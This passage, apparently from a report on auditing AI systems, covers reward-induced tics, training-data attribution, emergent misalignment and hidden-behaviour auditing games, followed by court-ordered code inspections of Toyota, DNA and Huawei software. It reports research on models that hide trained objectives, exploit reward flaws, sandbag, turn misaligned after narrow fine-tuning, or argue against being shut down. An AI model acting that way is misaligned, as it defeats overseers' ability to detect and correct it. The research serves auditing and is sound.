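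The comparison doesn't prove that the reward signal responded to the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. An auditor could test this by replacing only "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again. Training would favour answers that mention goblins in either case, so the cause matters mainly for repairing the reward.

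The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned the creatures without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from training with the Nerdy prompt to the model's general behaviour. The parallel increase is good evidence for this, although some other change in training could have raised both rates. Training the model again without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

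The habit also spread through reuse of the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning produced answers that mentioned creatures more often, some of these answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned from them. OpenAI found many entries with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Estimating how much the entries with tic words affected the model would require training-data attribution.

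Run-time checks such as TrainCheck would probably not have flagged any of this. OpenAI's approach could work for more serious habits if an auditor can count them. For the office assistant that emails suppliers unasked, the auditor could compare how often it sends such emails in different product settings, then check whether any reward signal gives higher scores to attempts that include one.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it learned the habit. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

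OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can compare the two versions. Because the instruction is in Codex's prompt, another product that uses GPT-5.5 would need its own.

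## Experiments that trace behaviour inside trained models

An auditor who finds suspect examples in a model's training data, such as the goblin entries in the data for GPT-5.5, still doesn't know how much they changed the model. If retraining without them is too expensive, the auditor can try to estimate how the retrained model would differ, which is called training-data attribution, or look for the source of the behaviour in the model's activations. Researchers test both approaches on models whose training they control, so they know the right answer.

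### Estimating the effect of one training example

An influence function estimates how adding or removing one training example would change a model's behaviour. The technique comes from statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The previous record was an image model with 300 million.

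The derivation starts from a fully trained model. Let L(z, θ) be the error, or loss, on example z when the weights are θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. Training has found the weights θ* at which J is lowest, so the gradient ∇J is zero there. If example m now gets a small extra weight ε, the lowest point moves to where

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(m, θ) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(m, θ*) = 0. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. The weights therefore move at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(m, θ*). Let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the office assistant calls its email function. Then

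change in f ≈ −ε × ∇f × H⁻¹ × ∇L(m, θ*)

where ε is 1/N for adding a copy of the example and −1/N for removing it.

The gradient on the example, ∇L, determines in which direction and how strongly that example pushes the weights. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move, so its inverse determines how far that push moves them, given the rest of the data. The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f, converts that movement into a change in the behaviour.

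Take a model with a single weight, which predicts θx for an input x and has a loss of half the squared error. Its six training examples, written as (x, y), are (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 7), (2, 6) and (2, 6). The best weight is θ = 3. The behaviour f is the prediction for x = 3, which is 9. To estimate the effect of removing (1, 7), an auditor needs three numbers:

- The gradient on the example is x(θx − y) = 1 × (3 − 7) = −4.
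- The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2, so its inverse is 0.5.
- The gradient of f is 3.

The estimated change is (1/6) × 3 × 0.5 × (−4) = −1, for a new prediction of 8. Retraining on the other five examples gives 7.91, a change of −1.09. The estimate is slightly off because the formula extrapolates linearly from the current weights.

The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute directly. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million. They also saved computation by calculating ∇f × H⁻¹ once for each behaviour, then multiplying the result by the gradient of every training example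 they wanted to score.

A second, conceptual difficulty is that the derivation of influence functions assumes the trained weights are the unique minimum of the training loss. Developers stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues altered the Hessian so that it always has an inverse. The resulting score describes a small adjustment near the trained weights, and they acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks had matched actual retraining poorly.

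The researchers also examined a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top-scoring training texts shared short strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top texts included a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another about a man struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that the model was imitating stories more than planning to preserve itself. However, the dialogue came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the scores came from pretrained models, so the analysis did not cover any contribution from fine-tuning. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the training texts.

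### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Even when the texts with the highest influence scores seem to explain a behaviour, removing them from the training data might not change it. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence scores on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty over whether training had converged, and the definition of influence itself, which relies on changes in a model's weights even though these need not produce corresponding changes in its behaviour.

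Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through every step of the training run, so it does not need to assume that training reached an optimum. This gives the metagradient, a list of how sensitive the final behaviour is to the weight given to each training example. To test the method, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

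*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that calculating a metagradient takes about as much compute as the training run. An auditor with one question about one set of examples might as well retrain the model. With many sets to test, the metagradient saves compute because it predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data.

The accuracy seems to depend on the length of the run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the method to the full training of a model with 86 million weights, and the calculation overflowed. Small changes can grow at every step. If each step magnified a change by 1%, 10,000 steps would magnify it by a factor of about 10⁴³. After the researchers capped the growth, the predictions correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million weights, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. An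 auditor could therefore trust the method more for a short round of fine-tuning than for pretraining.

Retraining is an imperfect standard too, because two runs on the same data can give different models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that agreement with such noisy retraining results doesn't guarantee that a method finds more relevant examples.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested relevance directly by training two small models, one on the full training data and one on the same data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive like "himself". If only the full model learned the corresponding grammar rule, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

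The share of the top ten that had the property varied widely. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives the best figure was 30%, although an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, the best figures were 35% for a model trained on a mixed collection of texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Keyword search did worse here than the best influence method.

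A sentence without the property may still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and the researchers judged most of the other top-scoring grammar sentences indirectly relevant. But for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. An auditor who looked for the origin of the supplier's email this way might get a list of texts about suppliers, few of which describe anybody forwarding a summary.

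The best scores also required a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differed only in the property, so an auditor with a single bad transcript would have to write a matching good one. Reproducing the experiments would take about 730 GPU hours. They covered only models with GPT-2's architecture, each trained once on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

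Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that plausibly depend on recognisable examples, but unsafe behaviour can also come from data that doesn't resemble it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model trained this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

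This is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also causes it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading the data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

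The effect also occurred in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers in one field, and it became misaligned in others. An auditor investigating harmful financial suggestions therefore can't rule out the reward code for car advice as the cause just because it deals with another subject. Training in which models exploited flaws in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

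Other researchers have found the effect in open models, though its size varies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of samples, and the same code presented as teaching material did so in 4.5% to 8.0%, which did not reproduce the original contrast. Another model usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the grader or the threshold substantially shifts the rate for the same answers. Rates from different experiments are therefore not comparable.

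A text search for praise of dictators would find nothing in a training set of insecure code, so attribution could help here in a way that reading the data can't. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to select examples, retrained, and got higher or lower rates of misalignment as the scores predicted. Filtering the examples by scores for features such as wrongness and assertiveness worked less well. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers couldn't identify what made them influential.

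*Concept Influence* (2026) ties the quantity f to a direction inside the model that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than to the loss on one answer. This separated good examples from bad more cleanly than standard influence functions did. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model substantially more "evil" than training on the full mixed dataset. An auditor can use this ranking to decide which examples to remove first, then retrain the model to confirm their effect.

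### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model shows the behaviour but an earlier version didn't, an auditor can also compare the two versions' activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and some match recognisable themes such as sarcasm or refusal.

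Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice:

1. They ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and measured the average activation of each of 2.1 million features.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They tested each one by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.
4. They read the texts that activated the strongest features most, to work out what each feature represents.

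Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. Adding them to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. The researchers called the most effective one a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before tests of the model's answers revealed a problem.

Steering matters because a change in a feature's activation shows only a correlation with behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. Of the features picked as likely causes, 20% produced misalignment when steered. Steering one of them raised the misalignment rate to 62% in a model that had reached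 at most 35% through bad training data. Steering random features from the same list had almost no effect, so the misalignment isn't simply a side effect of disturbing the model.

A feature that can produce a behaviour may not be the one that causes it in the faulty model. In two of the four models, subtracting the feature that best induced misalignment did not consistently remove the misalignment from the badly trained versions. Subtracting a feature from the faulty model is the more relevant test for an auditor because it corresponds to removing a component from the system.

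Nadaf intervened during training instead. He extracted a small group of directions from the Qwen model before fine-tuning, by having it process the same text with a "reckless" and a "cautious" speaker. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This supports the idea that bad data amplifies a persona the model already has. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented much of the learning as well as its spread beyond that task. The result comes from one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the explanation for emergent misalignment as still contested.

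If the persona was there before fine-tuning, it presumably came from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, though fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did. The results don't prove that such documents cause the persona, but they don't rule it out either. Fine-tuning on a story differs from pretraining on it, and the researchers had to search a public collection of web pages because the models' own pretraining data is undisclosed.

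Newer tools train one set of features on both versions of a model, to separate the features they share from those unique to one version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found a feature that controlled the trained-in behaviour in all ten of its test models, compared with six for an earlier method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models of different designs and found features linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two models based on Qwen, and to refusals over copyright in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Such tools may work better on test models than on commercial releases. Training on one narrow topic leaves an unusually clear mark, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests, while a commercial release changes many things at once.

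### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it, whereas a careful reader could recognise the insecure code or bad advice behind emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, after which the student also favoured owls. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and with code and reasoning text as well as numbers, but mainly when teacher and student had started from the same weights.

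Blank and colleagues, who used 10,000 samples per student, explain the transfer through steering. The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and that shift slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Restoring the original value along this direction in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The explanation also predicted which traits would fail to transfer. Steering couldn't make the model favour four of the animals, and training on numbers didn't work for those four either.

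Other results conflict with parts of this account:

- Blank and colleagues found that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, a training method that scales the update for each weight separately, and that in their experiments it occurred only when they trained small adapters instead of the full model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), named after the usual way to train adapters, likewise attributes it to that method.
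- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without either condition, and between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size and design. In some models, how often each number appeared carried much of the signal.
- *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, because the teacher's preferences reach the numbers through quirks of its own network.

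Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the models tested. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used base models, some with only 160 million weights, while Blank and colleagues used larger chat models. The disagreement matters to the auditor of the office assistant because the data contractor may have generated the dialogues with another company's model. The auditor could rule out a hidden trait from an unrelated model only if transfer needs shared starting weights.

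Two experiments could help find the cause, since reading the dialogues would not be enough. Earlier work cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. The auditor could have a different model paraphrase the dialogues and then retrain the assistant on the paraphrases. If the assistant stopped sending unrequested emails, the cause would be in the wording and not in what the dialogues describe. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a less demanding check, which identifies the trait by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions for words in the base model. This check needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the data.

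### Searching for a behaviour that nobody has reported

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. An auditing game tests whether people can find a behaviour they haven't been told about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. One technique from this work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal knowledge it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

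Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI investigator on 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to show each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to disclose its behaviour when asked. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised disclosures.

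The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one other tool. It made 16 attempts with each pairing of model and tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
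| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read the activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. For models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

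The investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. In a model that cheated on tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. It also followed false leads when honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable investigator might do better, so the scores depend on both the tool and the investigator's skill in using it.

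*AuditBench* doesn't settle whether white-box access is worth having. None of its tools compares the model with an earlier version or searches the training data, and those comparisons worked best in the experiments on emergent misalignment. *AuditBench* also cites a separate game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, in which black-box access wasn't enough. These success rates don't apply to the cryptographic backdoors discussed earlier, whose trainers would use far stronger concealment.

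### Questions with reliable answers

The evidence is strongest for questions about a short, recent stage of training, and for tests that change something and measure the result.

| Question | Method | Best result against a known answer | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples in a short fine-tuning run mattered? | Metagradients | Correlation of 0.97 with retraining | 2 billion weights |
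| Which examples in a full training run mattered? | Metagradients | Correlation of 0.22 | 86 million |
| Which internal feature can raise or lower a known behaviour? | Model comparison and steering | Misalignment raised to 62%, or lowered to about 1% | Up to 27 billion; also shown in GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed |
| Which behaviour has somebody trained in? | AI investigator | 58% success with ten guesses | 70 billion |

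Grosse and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model isn't in the table because they didn't retrain it to check the scores. Checking attribution for the full training of a commercial model would take at least one more training run of the same size, and only the developer could do it.

If retraining the office assistant without the contractor's dialogues stopped the unrequested emails, influence scores could narrow the search to a few hundred dialogues, and a second round of retraining could confirm the choice. If the emails continued, the auditor could test whether the base model already has the tendency. But no current method can reliably trace the tendency to particular letters among the billions of pretraining examples.

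## Source-code inspections ordered by courts and governments

Outsiders have inspected private code in other industries for much longer than in AI, usually because a court or government obtained access for them. They have studied the throttle software in Toyota's cars, a DNA program used in New York's criminal cases and the software in Huawei's telecoms equipment. In each case programmers had written the behaviour in question, so inspectors could in principle find a cause in the software by reading the code, but the two inspections of Toyota's code still led to opposite headlines.

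### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

In 2002, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with an electronic system. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and software controls how far a motor opens the throttle, which regulates engine power by letting in air. Some drivers complained that their cars sped up on their own and that the brakes barely worked. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause.

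NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) counted 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration from 2000 to 2010, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas. The software team focused on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. It worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled, and agreed not to remove source code or design documents. Toyota supplied the computers, its compiler, and software to translate the Japanese comments in the code. Toyota's engineers answered more than 100 formal requests. NASA encrypted its tools and interim results because they were on Toyota's machines.

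The program had about 296,000 lines of C, not counting comments and blank lines. In its software appendix, NASA describes several methods:

- Static analysers searched for common coding errors. One of them, Coverity, gave 418 warnings, or 1.41 per thousand lines. The different analysers gave largely different warnings, so relying on one would have missed much of what the others reported.
- A model checker called Spin explored every possible execution of simplified models of the code. It found some potential faults, but all of them required unrealistic delays and none led to unintended acceleration.
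- Simulations reproduced the throttle control, and the team compared them with test benches and real cars.
- A timing tool calculated the longest time that a task could take to run.

NASA was left with two hypothetical ways in which the electronics could open the throttle without recording a fault code. In the first, two separate electrical faults in the pedal sensors would imitate a pressed pedal. The team found one such fault, caused by a tin whisker (a hair-like growth of metal), in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. In the second, the main processor would malfunction and the chip that monitors it would not detect the malfunction. The team searched the code for a path to such a malfunction and found none.

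NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. It added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can show that such complex electronics and software are free of errors. The team had no car that reproduced the behaviour, and road testing could not have settled the matter either. Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles, while Toyota had done 35 million miles of system tests between 2005 and 2010. At that rate, the expected number of events in the tests was 0.025, even if the electronics had caused every one.

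The U.S. Department of Transportation left out these reservations when it announced the results. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, said there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota welcomed the findings and said its system was designed and tested to ensure that such acceleration could not happen on the road.

### Michael Barr's testimony

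Michael Barr, an embedded software expert, reviewed the same code for people suing Toyota. In an account published in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he says he led seven engineers from January 2012 and wrote a report of more than 800 pages. They worked in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements.

In October 2013 Barr testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr says that he had about 18 months with the code, compared with NASA's four, and that NASA lacked some important facts.

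| Subject | What NASA believed, according to Barr | What Barr found |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of critical variables | The software always kept them | Several variables had none, including the target throttle angle |
| Memory that corrects flipped bits | Present in the main processor | Absent |
| Use of the stack | 41% at most | 94%, before counting recursion |
| Code of the monitor chip | Toyota did not provide it | Barr's team reviewed it |

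The stack is an area of memory that holds temporary data for the functions in progress. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes, so 94% usage left about 250 free. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, could use up the rest and overwrite neighbouring operating-system data. Barr says that Toyota had underestimated stack use partly because its call graph missed function calls made through pointers and its analysis ignored about 350 library and assembly functions. Toyota then gave the incorrect figure to NASA.

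Barr's explanation of the crash centred on one of the software's 24 tasks, which he called Task X. This task turned the pedal's position into a throttle command and contained all five of the system's fail-safe modes. If corrupted memory stopped Task X, a second task would keep driving the throttle motor with the last command, and the pedal would have no effect. The watchdog, a mechanism that restarts failed software, could not detect the loss of most tasks.

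Engineers tested this by fault injection, deliberately stopping tasks in real cars. In one test, after Task X stopped, a car accelerated for 30 seconds and passed 90 miles per hour without any fail-safe acting. The monitor chip did cut power when the brake pedal changed position. But if the driver was already pressing the brake, even lightly, when the task stopped, the driver had to release it completely to end the acceleration.

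Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the software defect behind the crash "with 100% certainty". He listed several kinds of bug that could corrupt memory, but restarting the car would have erased the evidence. He argued that a failure of Task X was more likely than not, because he saw no sign of a mechanical fault or a trapped pedal and there was testimony that the driver had used the brakes.

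The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The company had not accepted Barr's analysis. Two months before the verdict, it had asked a federal court to exclude his report from another case, arguing that the report introduced a new theory too late, according to *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013). In testimony quoted on Barr's slides, a Toyota witness said that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important.

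### Why the two inspections disagreed

NASA and Barr answered different questions. NASA looked for a defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself and could realistically occur on the road, and found none with the tools it used. Barr argued that the design allowed one memory error to deprive the driver of control over the throttle, and that such an error was the most likely cause of one crash. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Both conclusions could be correct, because a system can have a dangerous weakness that seldom or never causes an accident.

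The main disagreement is over how likely the failure was. NHTSA (2015) examined Barr's theory after a Corolla owner cited it in a petition. The agency objected that Barr had not identified a specific defect, and that nobody had reproduced the failure under real driving conditions without artificially stopping the task. It also said the theory could not be tested scientifically, because by Barr's own count 24 tasks can fail in more than 16 million combinations, each in thousands of vehicle states.

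The agency's strongest argument is that the failure of Task X does not match the typical complaint, in which a slow-moving car surges just as the driver brakes. If the driver's foot is on the brake when Task X stops, the throttle should already be at idle and would stay there. If the foot is elsewhere, pressing the brake cuts the power. Barr answered that the same memory error could also change the stored throttle command, which had no backup copy. This is possible in the code, but NHTSA noted that no test had demonstrated it.

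NHTSA also searched complaints and warranty records for cars that lost power when the driver braked, as the theory predicts, and found none. Barr argued that most fault codes also depended on Task X, which would weaken the evidence from missing codes but wouldn't explain why drivers had not described the symptom.

NHTSA had data-recorder readings from before impact for 17 Corolla crashes. Twelve showed no braking, and in 11 of those the driver had pressed the accelerator in the last second. The Corolla's controller came from another supplier and ran different software, so these readings don't test Task X. They show, however, that a driver can sincerely report braking and be mistaken, which matters for a case that relied partly on testimony about the brakes.

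Independent experts have not settled the matter. In 2016, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine published a critique of Barr's testimony. The critique's author disclosed that several carmakers had since hired the author's company.

### A hidden function in DNA software

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of a sample:

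LR = P(DNA results | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The program calculates a ratio for each of several loci, places in the genome where people differ, and multiplies the ratios together.

The defence lawyer Clinton Hughes and his team used their own program, reQBT, to check FST's answers. According to an account published by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, the two programs often agreed on the laboratory's validation data, but they sometimes disagreed and the team could not tell which was wrong. In late 2016, a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give FST's source code to the defence in a criminal case.

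Nathan Adams, the defence's expert, found a function in FST that discarded data under certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes the function as contrary to the method the laboratory had presented in testimony, publications and conference talks. FST had been used in more than a thousand cases since 2010, and nobody outside the laboratory knew about the function until Adams read the code.

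Discarding data can help or harm a suspect's case. Suppose that three loci have ratios of 10, 5 and 0.02. Their product is 1, which is no evidence either way. If the program drops the third locus, the product is 50, which counts against the suspect. If it drops the first locus instead, the product is 0.1, which favours the suspect. The function's overall effect therefore has to be measured.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accuser*, ran FST on 439 samples. The function discarded data in 104 of them (23.7%) and skewed the results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The 23.7% is not the share of wrong conclusions. Some of the 104 results may have changed too little to matter in a trial, and the mix of samples in real cases may differ.

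Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, confirm that FST can ignore a locus and specify that the laboratory had validated the program only for mixtures from two or three people. Outsiders did not learn of the locus-dropping function from that validation, even though the function was active in almost a quarter of the samples that Matthews and colleagues ran.

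At first, a protective order kept the code from the public. Caproni lifted it in 2017 after the news organisation ProPublica argued that disclosure was in the public interest, according to SOFREP's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*. ProPublica then published the code, and people convicted with the help of FST could find out whether the function had affected their results.

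### Matching Huawei's source to its products

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, had a broader task than Adams, who had to explain one program. Year after year, it examined Huawei equipment used in British telecoms networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but an oversight board reported on its work to the government's National Security Adviser. HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) is the board's fifth annual report. John Gilmore, a long-standing campaigner for privacy and free software, describes a team of about 50 people with security clearance and full access to Huawei's source code (Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*).

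The board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. Gilmore considers the security problems typical of the industry.

Equipment runs binaries, which are compiled from source code. A reviewer who has approved the source still needs evidence that the binary in the equipment came from it. The obvious test is to compile the source again and compare the two binaries byte by byte.

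Comparing a rebuilt file with the shipped one works only if the build is reproducible. A compiler may write the time or a folder name into its output, and a different version may choose different instructions for the same source. If the two files differ in 40,000 places, most of the differences might be harmless, but one might be a removed password check. To tell them apart, the reviewers would have to analyse the binary itself, as the researchers who studied emission software in diesel cars did. To avoid that analysis, they need the manufacturer's exact compiler, settings and files, and a build process that gives the same output every time.

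Gilmore notes that the 2019 report faulted Huawei for failing to provide reproducible binaries. In 2020, the HCSEC Oversight Board could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the long-term risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Interference by Huawei doesn't seem to have been the reason, since Ernst & Young's auditors had no major concern about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded progress on matching source to binaries, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020.

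The HCSEC Oversight Board had said that it did not blame the Chinese state for the defects it found in Huawei's equipment. Huawei (2019) went too far in claiming that the board's 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors, because reviewers who can't match the source code to the product can't vouch for what the product contains. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argues more reasonably that the discovery of problems showed the arrangement was working.

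### Applying the lessons to AI developers

An AI audit that took 18 months, as Barr's inspection did, would need a preserved copy of the product, because the product would change many times before the audit ended. The software in a 2005 Camry was still available to study in 2013, but at least two-fifths of the code in OpenAI's Codex was new after three months. To investigate the office assistant's email to the supplier, an auditor would need the code, weights, prompts, settings and logs from the day it was sent.

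Auditors should also measure important figures themselves. NASA had access to the code and constant help from Toyota's engineers but, if Barr is right, still relied on a wrong figure for the stack and a wrong description of the memory. An AI developer could make the same kind of honest mistake about whether its graders see the chain of thought, as OpenAI's scan of its own training runs showed. A developer may also lack information an auditor needs. Toyota never received the source code for its monitor chip from the supplier, and a company that rents a model from another company similarly has no access to the model's weights.

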